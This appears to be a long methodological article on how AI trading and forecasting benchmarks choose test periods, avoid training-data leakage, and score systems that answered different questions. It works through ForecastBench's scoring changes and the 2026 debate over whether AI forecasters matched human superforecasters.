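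The short period helps explain this fragility. With only 12 returns, a trade that fills one step later can noticeably change the measured variability. When Xue ranked the same volatile-market runs by total return, tau was 0.70. But tau did not rise steadily with longer tests. On a smaller board of nine traders, it was 0.44 with 12 decisions, 0.83 with 30, 0.39 with 60 and 0.89 with 120. Because the prices are artificial, the study cannot show how often real leaderboards would change this way.

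### What longer tests found

A longer period can include more kinds of market. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) re-examines two published trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent, using a testing framework called FINSABER. It begins with four shares from October 2022 to April 2023, a period for which researchers had reported good results.

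FinMem's developers reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla, while holding the share lost 20.5%. Li and colleagues got 19.9% with one language model and 5.3% with another. On Netflix, holding the share gained 43.1%, more than FinMem's reported 36.4%.

They then extended the test to 2004–2024, or as far back as the data allowed, and kept the same four shares. FinMem earned 42.2% a year on Tesla, against 37.8% for holding the stock, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.94). On the other three shares, holding or another simple strategy matched or beat both agents.

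Four famous companies are still a sample biased toward high returns, since they became famous by doing well. Li and colleagues therefore also drew five shares at random for each test window from the companies then in the S&P 500, including ones that later left the stock market. Holding those shares earned 6.7% a year, while FinAgent earned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1%. The training data for the agents' language models may have covered most of those years, which could have given the agents an advantage.

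In one version of the test, which picked shares with strong recent gains, FinAgent earned more than holding (14.0% a year against 9.9%), but its Sharpe ratio was much lower (0.10 against 0.38).

Two decades can still contain few examples of a particular market condition. Li and colleagues report that both agents did badly in bear markets, which they define as years when the S&P 500 falls by at least 20%. Only 2008 appears to meet that definition in their period, because the fall in 2022 was slightly too small. Their finding is therefore based on roughly one episode.

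The same caution applies to *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten language models on Chinese shares over 548 trading days, from January 2024 to April 2026. The market index gained 36.9% overall, but it rose 24.3% in one window of about two months and 12.1% in another, and fell about 2% over the remaining time. An agent's rank therefore depended heavily on whether it held shares during those two short rallies.

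Zhu and colleagues also ran tests on ten shorter windows of about 43 trading days, labelled by market condition. Because they tested only one model on these windows, we can't tell whether the order of models changes between rising and falling markets. The ten models can be compared only on the long period, where Qwen3.6-Plus came first on total return and Claude Opus 4.7 came fourth. After the researchers removed the effects of the market and of trading styles, Claude Opus 4.7 came first with a stock-selection return of 0.2%, and the other nine models had negative stock-selection returns.

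Most people consult a past ranking because they expect it to hold in the future. *FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using four trading agents made by combining two agent designs with two language models. Each agent learned from market data up to July 2026. The researchers froze what the agents had learned and ranked them by how well they would have traded from 2020 to 2026. Then they let the agents trade and keep learning in nine invented futures running to the end of 2035, including a debt crisis and an energy blockade. All four agents faced the same prices, trading costs and limits.

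The past ranking did not carry over to the nine future rankings. Its median rank correlation with them was −0.80, and the past winner came first in just one. Only 17 of 54 pairwise orders stayed the same, compared with an average of 27 expected by chance.

This result is a good reason to distrust rankings on data the systems have learned from, but it doesn't show that past rankings usually reverse. The past ranking used the same data the agents had learned from, so it may have favored whichever agent had fitted that history most closely. Four agents can be ranked in only 24 ways, and one unusual past ranking would disagree with many futures at once. Each agent also ran only once in each future, and nobody knows how likely the futures are.

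### Periods that a model may remember

Testing a model on dates before its training cutoff, when its training data end, measures memory as well as skill. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the real movements was 0.69, compared with 0.25 for stretches after its cutoff, where the 95% interval included zero.

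Scoring systems with different cutoffs over the same period can favour the newer ones. Claude Haiku 5.5's cutoff is June 2026, so it may know about the first half of Wang's 2026 period, but Llama 3.2 3B's cutoff is December 2023, so it cannot.

Paleka and colleagues warn that published cutoff dates are unreliable, so starting the test after the latest one may not solve the problem. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 described a November 2023 meeting between the US and Chinese presidents when its instructions gave a later cutoff, although it may have guessed the date from earlier reports. They regard a model's release date as the only strict limit, but suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff as a practical alternative. StockBench's main period, March to June 2025, meets the practical standard for GPT-OSS-120B but not the strict one, because OpenAI released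 the model that August.

Each new release moves the earliest clean date forward, which shortens the period over which all systems can be compared. Zhu and colleagues instead disguised the shares and dates. When ten language models tried to undo the disguise, their first guess at a share's identity was right at most 3% of the time. The disguise also changed how Step-3.5-Flash behaved without market data, since the model traded when it could see the real share codes and held cash when it could not. Disguise works for prices, but it is hard to see how an organiser could disguise a question about a named politician and still leave enough information to answer it.

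A test on past events can also inflate scores if the systems can look up what happened. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 61 past forecasting questions and access to the web. The agents' scores fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100 when the researchers filtered out pages that were too recent or revealed the answer.

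In Wang's data, a simple rule that traded on headlines gained 0.32% per trade when the simulation matched news to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.07% per trade when the simulation used the minute of publication and the next available price. The difference came from headlines published after the market closed.

Even the choice of questions can reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues use the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a 2025 test includes the question as already resolved, the answer must be no. They estimate that such early resolutions reveal the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another.

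### Four ways to set the period

Organisers can use one long fixed period, report results for several market conditions separately, keep a rolling window of recent results, or count all results to date. These options treat new systems and old results differently.

| Option | How a new system joins | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed period | By replaying all of it, if a replay is possible | They stay valid and comparable |
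| Separate conditions | By replaying each one | They stay comparable within each condition |
| Rolling window | After a minimum number of recent rounds | They drop out as the window moves |
| Everything to date | At once, with recent events only | They count for good |

A fixed period makes comparisons simple, but newer models may have been trained on text about it. If the test was live, models released later cannot take part at all. Wang notes that the 50 days of LiveTradeBench cannot be repeated for them.

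Reporting results separately for each market condition shows which system to choose if the market falls, while a single average hides this. Each condition needs several episodes, however, because one crash may not represent others.

FutureX, a live forecasting benchmark with new questions every week, uses a rolling window. According to Chai and colleagues, its overall leaderboard fits ratings to the latest eight weeks and lists only agents that entered at least three weekly rounds. Their own agent ranked fourth, second, first and sixth in four successive weeks, so a leaderboard based on a single week would be very unstable.

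A longer window gives steadier scores but is slower to reflect improvement. In 2023, *1 Year Reputation* announced that Numerai, which runs a leaderboard of models that people enter in its weekly rounds, was extending its window from 20 rounds to a year. One stated aim was to measure long-term performance.

A rolling window can also change the ranking when neither system has changed. Suppose system A has a Brier score of 0.10 in week one and 0.20 in every later week, while system B scores 0.19 every week. With an eight-week window, A averages 0.1875 over weeks one to eight and leads. A week later, week one drops out of the window, A's average rises to 0.20, and B leads. If the average covered all weeks to date, A would lead through week nine, the two would tie in week ten, and B would lead from week 11.

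Scoring each system on every event it has faced uses the most data and suits systems that don't change. But an older system's average then includes events that newer systems never faced, which can raise or lower it. That average needs a correction before anyone compares it with those of newer systems.

A long period, with results for each market condition alongside the total, is probably the best default for an organiser who can replay events safely. A live benchmark whose entrants change every few months has little alternative to a rolling window, and its organiser should publish the results of each round so that readers can see what has dropped out of the window.

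### Checking a period

Readers should first check the reason for the start and end dates. Chen and colleagues explain that they wanted dates after the models' cutoffs and a period long enough to reduce noise. A rule such as "all of 2026" also leaves little room for choice. A period that starts just after a crash or ends at a peak needs an explanation.

A passive baseline shows how much anyone could have earned without skill, but it has to use the same assets the system could trade. In Wang's 2020 period, SPY gained 17.2%, while an equal investment in each of the 56 shares gained 40.1% because the list consists of companies that are large today. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%, which is more than SPY but less than the equal investment in the listed shares.

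The baseline's trading method also affects how well agents compare with it. In FORESIGHT-9, splitting money equally across 15 assets and then leaving it alone beat only 3 of 36 agent runs. Restoring the equal split every ten trading days beat 31, although Luo and colleagues warn that the way they built the price paths may favour this strategy.

The number of independent episodes in a period is the number of separate events that could have changed the systems' ranking. In a trading test these are rallies, crashes and long flat stretches, and in a forecasting test they are elections, wars or policy decisions that settled many questions. A 548-day period with two rallies provides about two tests of how an agent handles a rally.

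Finally, readers can split the period in half and rank the systems in each part. A skilled system should usually do well in both. If the same system leads both halves, that is only modest evidence of skill, since with six equally good systems this would happen by luck one time in six. If the leader changes, readers can check whether market conditions differed between the halves. If they did, the full-period ranking partly reflects how much of each condition the period included.

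## Comparing systems that answered different questions

Systems on the same leaderboard have often answered different questions, because they join at different dates and their software fails on some questions. Human volunteers also choose which questions to answer. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) studied the Good Judgment Project, where over 4,300 volunteers could forecast more than 300 events and almost 66% of the possible forecasts were missing.

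Raw average scores favor systems that answered easier questions. If 5% of events of some kind happen, a forecaster who knows only that rate and always says 5% gets an average Brier score of 0.0475. This takes no skill but is far better than the superforecasters' 0.086 on ForecastBench.

Suppose system P has a Brier score of 0.05 on questions where the average forecaster scores 0.04. System Q scores 0.20 on other questions, where the average forecaster scores 0.24.

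P's score relative to the average = 0.05 − 0.04 = +0.01

Q's score relative to the average = 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04

Lower scores are better, so P looks better on raw scores and Q looks better on relative scores. The relative scores compare the two systems fairly only if the forecasters in the two averages were about equally good. If P was compared with experts and Q with beginners, P could still be the better system.

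Scores can vary far more between questions than between systems. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports results for 12 configurations of AI forecasters, each run five times on 400 ForecastBench questions. The question accounted for 62.2% of the variation in scores and the configuration for 2.7%. The rest came from variation between runs and from some configurations suiting some questions better. The configurations came from one researcher's experiments, so they were probably more alike than the systems on a public leaderboard.

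### Scoring only the shared questions

The simplest solution is to compare two systems only on the questions both answered. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does this for language models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket. For each pair of models, it calculates the difference between their Brier scores on the shared questions. It estimates the uncertainty in that difference with a bootstrap, which recalculates it on many random resamples of the questions. This method needs no estimate of question difficulty, because both models answered the same questions.

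Comparing systems only on shared questions discards data. If ten systems each answer a random 80% of 500 questions, any two of them share about 320 questions, but all ten share only about 54. Bo and colleagues give the extreme case of two financial analysts, one covering car makers and the other telecommunications companies, who have no forecasts in common.

Comparing the systems pair by pair keeps more of the data, but each comparison then uses a different set of questions. As a result, system A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, which leaves no consistent ranking.

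Two systems with no shared questions can only be compared through a third forecaster, and the result may depend on which one. In Murphy's data, for example, Grok 4.20 from xAI entered a ForecastBench round due on 26 October 2025, and Foresight-32B from Lightning Rod Labs entered one due on 9 November. Each had 100 resolved market questions in the comparison. BLF, Murphy's own forecasting agent, answered both rounds. The table uses ForecastBench's Brier index, where higher is better.

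| Market questions | Grok 4.20 | Foresight-32B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw index | 79.5 | 81.0 | Foresight-32B |
| Gap to the market price | −1.9 | −0.6 | Foresight-32B |
| Gap to BLF | −1.9 | −5.7 | Grok 4.20 |

The market price scored 81.4 in October and 81.6 in November, so by that standard the two rounds were about equally hard. BLF scored 81.3 in October and 86.7 in November, which makes November look much easier and Foresight-32B's result less impressive.

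Much of this may be noise, because each round had only 100 questions. Of the four gaps in the table, only the one between Foresight-32B and BLF was statistically clear. When Murphy gave equal weight to market and dataset questions, Grok 4.20 led on the raw index and against both references.

### Peer scores

A peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. Metaculus builds it from the logarithm of the probability that each forecaster gave to what happened:

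Peer score = 100 × (forecaster's log score − average log score of all the others)

Suppose three people say 80%, 60% and 50%, and the event happens. Their log scores are −0.223, −0.511 and −0.693. The first person's peer score is 100 × (−0.223 + 0.602) = +37.9. The others get −5.3 and −32.6, and the three scores add up to zero, as peer scores on a question always do.

Subtracting the other systems' average score from each system's score doesn't weaken the incentive for honest forecasts, because a system can't change the others' scores by changing its own forecast. If every system answers every question, the subtraction doesn't change the ranking either.

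The weakness of peer scores is that they depend on the rivals' forecasts. The person who said 60% got −5.3 against rivals at 80% and 50%, but would get +29.4 with the same forecast against rivals at 50% and 40%. If the weakest bots leave a tournament halfway through, a bot that joins afterwards will get lower peer scores than an equally good one that was there from the start.

Metaculus averages peer scores over each question's lifetime and ranks tournament entrants by the sum, counting a skipped question as 0. A sum rewards participation. Someone who averages +5 on 100 questions gets 500 and ranks above someone who averages +8 on 50 questions and gets 400, but ranking by average score per answered question would reverse their order. The organisers may also reduce the weight of closely related questions so that one event doesn't count many times.

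Other researchers have changed the comparison group or the scale. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the median of the 11 forecasts that different people made just before it. Late forecasts, made when the answer is clearer, are then compared with forecasts based on much the same news.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the question's mean Brier score from each forecaster's score and divides by the standard deviation. The division stops a few questions with widely spread scores from dominating the average. However, it would give forecasters who knew about it in advance a reason to report probabilities they don't believe, because the standard deviation depends on the outcome.

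Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance and the rivals say 5%, 10% and 15%. The standard deviation of the rivals' Brier scores is 0.008 if the event doesn't happen and 0.073 if it does. Dividing the scores by these standard deviations makes an error count about nine times as much when the event doesn't happen, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by saying about 1% instead of 10%. The study rescored old forecasts, so nobody could respond to this incentive.

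### Subtracting the market's score

If a question has a market price, the price's Brier score can measure the question's difficulty. Subtracting it from a system's Brier score gives Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's alpha with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The result doesn't depend on which other systems entered, so a system that joins in 2026 is compared with the same kind of baseline as one from 2024. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* includes the market price as an extra forecaster partly to show how hard the events were.

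Subtracting the market's score assumes that a system's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus tested this on 423,396 resolved forecasts from ForecastBench and found that it doesn't hold for the average entrant. When the market's Brier score was 0.10 worse, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 worse. A typical system therefore appears to improve by 0.033 on questions where the market does 0.10 worse, even though its skill hasn't changed. That is almost twice the superforecasters' 0.0173 margin over the market.

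The bias is smaller for strong forecasters. Dominus grouped the forecasts by how close the market price was to 50%. Across all entrants, the average edge over the market differed by 0.035 between the closest and farthest groups. Among the 90 entrants that beat the market or were statistically level with it, the difference was 0.013. Correcting the superforecasters' score for their mix of questions moved it only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

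Organisers also have to choose which price to subtract. ForecastBench shows entrants a price from ten days before the forecasts are due, but measures difficulty with the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. An entrant that copied the price it was shown would score about 0.008 worse than the due-date price. Using the due-date price is sensible when systems can look up current prices, but harsh on those that can't.

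Many questions, such as whether a country's protest count will rise next month, have no market price, so organisers have to estimate their difficulty from the entrants' own scores.

### Two-way fixed effects

A two-way fixed-effects model treats each score as the sum of two terms, one for the system and one for the question:

Score = system term + question term

The following table can be solved by hand. Each system skipped one question, and every pair of systems shares just one.

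| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.04 | 0.10 | skipped | 0.07 |
| System B | 0.06 | skipped | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| System C | skipped | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

System A has by far the best raw average, but it skipped question 3, the hardest. On question 1, A scored 0.02 better than B. On question 2, C scored 0.02 better than A. So C should be 0.04 better than B, which is the gap between them on question 3. If the system terms add up to zero, they are −0.02 for C, 0 for A and +0.02 for B. The question terms are then 0.04, 0.10 and 0.24. The adjusted order, from best to worst, is C, A, B.

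Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer looks for the terms that leave the smallest squared errors. Murphy describes a simple way to do it:

1. Set each question's term to the average score on that question. Here that gives 0.05, 0.09 and 0.24.
2. Set each system's term to its average distance from those question terms. That gives 0 for A, +0.015 for B and −0.015 for C.
3. Subtract the system terms from the scores, recalculate the question terms and repeat until nothing changes. System B's term goes from 0.015 to 0.019 and ends at 0.02.

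After one pass, the result is close to a peer score because each system has only been compared with the average on its questions. Later passes also adjust for how good the other systems on each question were, which corrects the main fault of peer scores as long as enough systems answered overlapping sets of questions.

The model assumes that one system beats another by the same amount on every question. This assumption is most doubtful when two systems have few questions in common. Suppose an old system and a new one share no questions, but a third system answered every question. The old system beat the third by 0.01 on easy questions, and the new one beat it by 0.03 on hard questions. The model puts the new system ahead of the old one by 0.02. But if all gaps are three times as wide on hard questions, the old system would also have beaten the third by 0.03 there, so the old and new systems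 are equally good.

The linking system may also become less accurate over time. A language model that learned nothing after 2024 will probably struggle more with questions about 2026. Its poor scores would make the linking system overestimate how hard those questions are, and so overrate every newer system that answered them. ForecastBench therefore leaves models out of its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, according to Dominus.

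### Item response models

Exam boards have a similar problem when candidates sit different papers. Many of them use item response theory, which estimates the ability of each candidate together with the features of each question. In a common version, for answers that are right or wrong:

Chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong people from weak ones. If a question has *b* = 0 and *a* = 3, two people with abilities of 0 and 1 have a 50% and a 95% chance of answering correctly. If *a* = 0.3, their chances are 50% and 57%, so their answers are weak evidence of who is better.

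Bo and colleagues adapted the idea to probability forecasts. They rounded each forecast to one of six values from 0% to 100% and modelled the chance of each possible Brier score. In their model, a forecaster's estimated expertise depends on a sum of Brier scores, each weighted by the event's discrimination. Estimated discrimination ranged from 0.04 to 10.43 across 157 events from the Good Judgment Project, so some events counted more than 200 times as much as others.

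This drops the fixed-effects assumption that every question separates systems equally, but adds the assumption that all the questions measure one kind of skill. If a system is excellent at sport and poor at economics, its estimated expertise would depend on which subject it answered more often. Bo and colleagues also treat an event's difficulty as constant, although most events become easier to forecast as the deadline nears, so someone who forecasts late may look more expert than they are.

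The weights can also hide skill at forecasting rare changes. The model fitted 22 of the 157 events poorly and gave them low discrimination on average. In at least 13 of those 22, the status quo changed. Bo and colleagues consider some such events inherently unpredictable, and therefore no help in telling good forecasters from bad ones. But a user who wants early warnings of rare changes may care about exactly these events.

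Bo and colleagues' main test involved 241 very active forecasters. Among the 130 who continued into the next year, the expertise estimates explained 39% of the variation in that year's Brier scores, compared with 37% for past Brier scores. This is a small improvement, and the test provides little evidence about comparing forecasters who answered different questions, because these had made predictions for nearly all the events.

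The evidence on missing forecasts comes from a simulation of 300 forecasters by Bo and colleagues. With complete data, the correlation between estimated and true expertise was 0.97. With 80% of the forecasts missing, it was 0.88 if the gaps were random and 0.85 if they depended on the forecaster's expertise. The simulated forecasts were generated from the researchers' own model, so the data fit the model's assumptions. Real forecasters' expertise would probably be harder to estimate from so little data.

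### How ForecastBench adjusts its scores

ForecastBench first ranked entrants by plain Brier scores, which worked while everyone answered the same questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by the organisers Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, explains why they replaced this method in 2025. Each round now has 250 market and 250 dataset questions, and new rounds start every two weeks, so entrants from different years have answered different sets.

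The main leaderboard, which allows entrants to use search and other tools, works as follows:

1. Measure each question's difficulty. For a market question, this is the Brier score of the market price on the due date. For a dataset question, it is the question term from a two-way fixed-effects model.
2. Adjust every Brier score by subtracting the question's difficulty and adding back the average difficulty of all questions of that type.
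3. Average the adjusted scores separately for market and dataset questions, then take the plain mean of the two averages.
4. Convert the result to the Brier index.

If the market gave 80% to an event that happened, the question's difficulty is 0.04. If the average difficulty is 0.077, a system that said 90% gets an adjusted score of 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.077 = 0.047. Adding back the average puts the scores on the usual scale, so a system that always says 50% gets about 0.25.

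A second leaderboard tests models without tools. It uses fixed effects for market questions too, because measuring those models against a price they can't look up would be unfair.

Weighting the two question types equally gives individual questions unequal weight. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved, so each market question counted about nine times as much as a dataset question.

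The order of steps 3 and 4 can change which system ranks first. In Murphy's test, converting each question type's score to the index before averaging put an entry from Cassi AI ahead of Grok 4.20, 70.8 to 70.5. Averaging the Brier scores first put Grok 4.20 ahead, 0.096 to 0.098 (lower is better). ForecastBench's published figures from April 2026 match the second method. For example, superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and 63.9 on dataset questions, and their overall index was 70.9, while the plain mean of those two scores is 72.1.

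The average difficulty in step 2 changes as questions resolve. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the average difficulty had risen by 36.9%. Their forecasts and their score relative to the market hadn't changed. Everyone's score moves by the same constant, so the ranking on a given day is unaffected, but an index from April can't be compared with one from August.

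The index also gives slightly wrong incentives. Kučinskas and colleagues originally called it strictly proper. After a reader questioned this, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error and said it doesn't affect the ranking. On a single question, the index is just the absolute error with the scale reversed so that higher is better, so it isn't proper. Over hundreds of questions, each forecast has so little effect on the square root that honest reporting is almost exactly optimal.

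Dominus describes a simulation in which the organisers tested their adjustment. They compared several scoring methods by the rank correlation between the order each method produced and the forecasters' true skill.

| Method | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Absolute Brier skill score (relative to a reference forecast) | 0.78 |
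| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

Every correction did better than the raw score. The simulation included cases in which the market's difficulty differed from the forecasters' own, so it didn't assume that the market price is a perfect guide. But the organisers designed the simulation to test their own method, and the three corrections might rank differently under other assumptions about how systems differ.

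No adjustment can fully replace shared questions. Bastani and colleagues point out that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the comparison between them was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* raises the same objection to the later comparisons between people and AI systems.

### Filling in missing forecasts

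Benchmarks that require an answer to every question still have gaps, because software crashes or a model returns no usable number. Organisers often fill these gaps with substitute forecasts, a practice known as imputation. The choice of substitute determines whether a system can improve its score by not answering.

Suppose a weak system averages a Brier score of 0.15 on market questions and the crowd averages 0.08. The table shows the system's score if it skips a random subset of the questions.

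| Questions skipped | Gaps filled with the crowd forecast | Gaps filled with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Half | 0.115 | 0.200 |
| All | 0.080 | 0.250 |

Filling in a system's missing answers with the crowd forecast rewards it for skipping questions. ForecastBench originally did this for market questions. Karger and colleagues conceded that some might find it "overly-generous", but they didn't want to give an advantage to entrants who copied prices from the market websites. The best models answered every question. But most entrants do worse than the market price, so under this rule they could have improved their market score by skipping market questions.

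ForecastBench now assigns a 50% forecast to each unanswered question and lists only models that answered at least 95% of the questions. The 95% rule limits the penalty for missing forecasts, but the penalty can still affect the ranking. A system that answers 95% of the questions and scores 0.08 on those ends up with 0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0885. The increase of 0.0085 is half the gap between the superforecasters and the best AI systems in the figures used to introduce the Brier index.

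Metaculus' zero for a skipped question lies between these two treatments. It helps weak forecasters, hurts strong ones and has no effect on average ones. Fixed-effects and item response models can leave missing answers out, but this assumes that a system's missing answers are unrelated to how well it would have done. A system that is bad at economics and crashes mostly on economics questions will look better than it is.

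Penalising missing forecasts can also make a ranking reflect software reliability. Murphy tested whether forecasting agents improve when they keep a structured summary of their beliefs as they search. With the model Kimi K2.5, the agent submitted a forecast on 82.4% of market questions with the summary and 6.2% without it. Each failed run counted as a forecast of 50%, so the summary appeared to improve forecasting greatly. Murphy left these results out of the comparison because they mixed the quality of the forecasts with the ability to submit one. A user who needs an answer every time would care about both. If organisers publish each system's coverage next to its score on the questions it answered, that user can judge the two separately.

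## A worked dispute: have AI forecasters matched the best humans?

In 2026, forecasters and AI researchers argued over whether the best AI systems had caught up with the best human forecasters. Both sides cited the ForecastBench leaderboard but looked at different parts of it and at different dates. The organisers had also changed its scoring scale a few months before the argument peaked.

### March: a new scale and a later parity date

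In March 2026 ForecastBench replaced the average Brier score on its leaderboard with the Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always saying 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Kučinskas and colleagues explain that an index of 70.6 is the score a forecaster would get by giving 70.6% to everything that happened and 29.4% to everything that didn't. The index differs from the share of questions a forecaster got right, because someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side every time but scores only 51.

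The switch did not change the ranking because ForecastBench averages the Brier scores first and then converts the average. Converting each question's score before averaging could have changed the order. Suppose system A misses by 30 percentage points on each of ten questions, while system B misses by 10 points on eight of them and by 80 points on the other two.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
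| Average Brier score | 0.090 | 0.136 |
| Index, converting the average | 70.0 | 63.1 |
| Index, converting each question and then averaging | 70.0 | 76.0 |

Converting question by question turns the index into plain absolute error, which is more lenient about B's two bad misses.

The link to absolute error also keeps the index from being strictly proper, but the incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as questions are added. With ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance of resolving yes, the best probability to report is only about 72%.

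The new scale did move a forecast that many people were watching, the date when AI systems would match the superforecasters. Suppose the best AI system's Brier score goes from 0.13 to 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10 at six-month intervals, and the superforecasters' score is 0.086. A straight line through the AI scores reaches 0.086 after another 8.4 months. On the index, the AI scores become 63.9, 65.4, 66.8 and 68.4, and before rounding each gain is slightly bigger than the last. A straight line doesn't capture this acceleration, so it reaches the superforecasters' 70.7 later, about 9.5 months after the last result.

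Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence that progress is closer to linear on one scale than on the other. The actual shift in the date, from March to May 2027, is also small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval ran from February 2026 to January 2028 on the old scale and from April 2026 to May 2028 on the new one.

### April: two leaderboards with different leaders

ForecastBench publishes a preliminary leaderboard and a tournament leaderboard, and in April 2026 they had different leaders.

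| | Preliminary | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Questions scored | Dataset questions only | Dataset and market questions, with equal weight |
| When a new system appears | After 225 resolved dataset questions, usually about 10 days | After 50 days |
| Leader in mid-April 2026 | A Google DeepMind system | The superforecaster median |

In March, four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, and some commentators took this as proof that AI had caught up. In April, Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' work, pointed out that three of the four had slipped below the superforecasters as more questions resolved. Such an early lead can easily be luck. After ten days, only dataset forecasts for seven days ahead can have resolved, so the preliminary leaderboard first measures a system on its shortest forecasts.

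On the tournament leaderboard, the superforecasters led on both question types. Their lead was wider on market questions, where they scored 80.3 and the best AI system scored 75.8. These scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI system's Brier score was about 50% worse.

The organisers chose the 50-day wait after finding that rankings on market questions become fairly stable by then, with about 70% of the systems in the top quarter staying there, according to Dominus. But the wait means the tournament leaderboard always describes AI as it was at least 50 days earlier, and developers release new systems every few weeks. In April, readers who wanted reliable evidence had good reason to prefer the tournament leaderboard, but they could still learn something from the preliminary one about where AI was heading. Google DeepMind's early results did turn out to be a sign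 of what was coming.

### July: the claim of parity

The public argument started on 2 July with *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander's evidence included conversations at a prediction-market conference, where one startup founder told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months. Such stories are weak evidence about AI forecasters in general, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk.

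Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. For each leading system, the institute tested the hypothesis that the system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters.

| Developer of the system | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two systems) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

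None of the four results is evidence of a difference. But the test can't prove equality either, because it would also give large p-values if the systems were somewhat worse but there were too few questions to detect the difference.

The institute's best argument is that several results supported the same conclusion. Systems from three developers had reached this level on live questions, whose answers no model could have memorised. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard by July. Cassi AI's system had also become the first AI entry to rank above them on market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events.

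Besides noting the age of its superforecaster predictions, the institute cautioned that its results could shift as more questions resolved. It also said the confidence intervals overlapped so much that they were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The institute has a stake in the dispute because it runs the benchmark, and a striking result brings attention and new entrants.

### Good Judgment's reply

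A week later, Good Judgment published *Not So Fast*, objecting mainly that AI systems that keep improving were being compared with a human result frozen in July 2024. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, since its customers pay for human forecasts. It also uses AI in its own work and says that, in a small sample of client projects, it hasn't found language models as good as its superforecasters.

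The objections to the 2024 baseline concern how the superforecasters worked as well as when. They answered many questions under time pressure, mostly alone and with little chance to update. According to Good Judgment, about eight of them forecast each question, while even its basic commercial jobs use at least 16 people who discuss the question and revise their forecasts. The company cites trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams beat individuals. That evidence is less clear than the company suggests. When Schuler and colleagues rescored the project's forecasts, they found a benefit from teamwork only on the score that ignored silent days.

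Good Judgment also objects to the questions. ForecastBench's sources and templates are now public, so developers can prepare for dataset questions that were new to the superforecasters in 2024. Some market questions resemble dataset questions. One of the institute's own examples was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a system can forecast using climate data without any political judgment.

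Good Judgment's most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. When ForecastBench showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with them, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted exactly the price it had seen. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. It says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions, as in September 2025, when they put a rate cut at 100% and the market was in the low 90s. That one case adds little evidence because the gain was so small. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064, so the superforecasters beat it by less than 0.01.

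A commenter on the announcement by Bastani and colleagues complained that ForecastBench's baseline puts AI systems at a disadvantage, because it compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters rather than with one superforecaster. The complaint applies less to Cassi AI's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

### August: comparing everyone with the market price

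The forum analysis by Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price instead of the human baseline. Of these, 442 did worse than the market price, and none beat it after a correction for 527 tests.

The correction matters because some entries will beat the price by luck. Dominus estimated that the true advantage could plausibly be zero for 90 entries. If it were zero for all 90, about two would still pass an uncorrected test, and two did. The table gives their Brier scores minus the market's, so negative numbers are better.

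| Entry | Score relative to the market | 95% interval | Uncorrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

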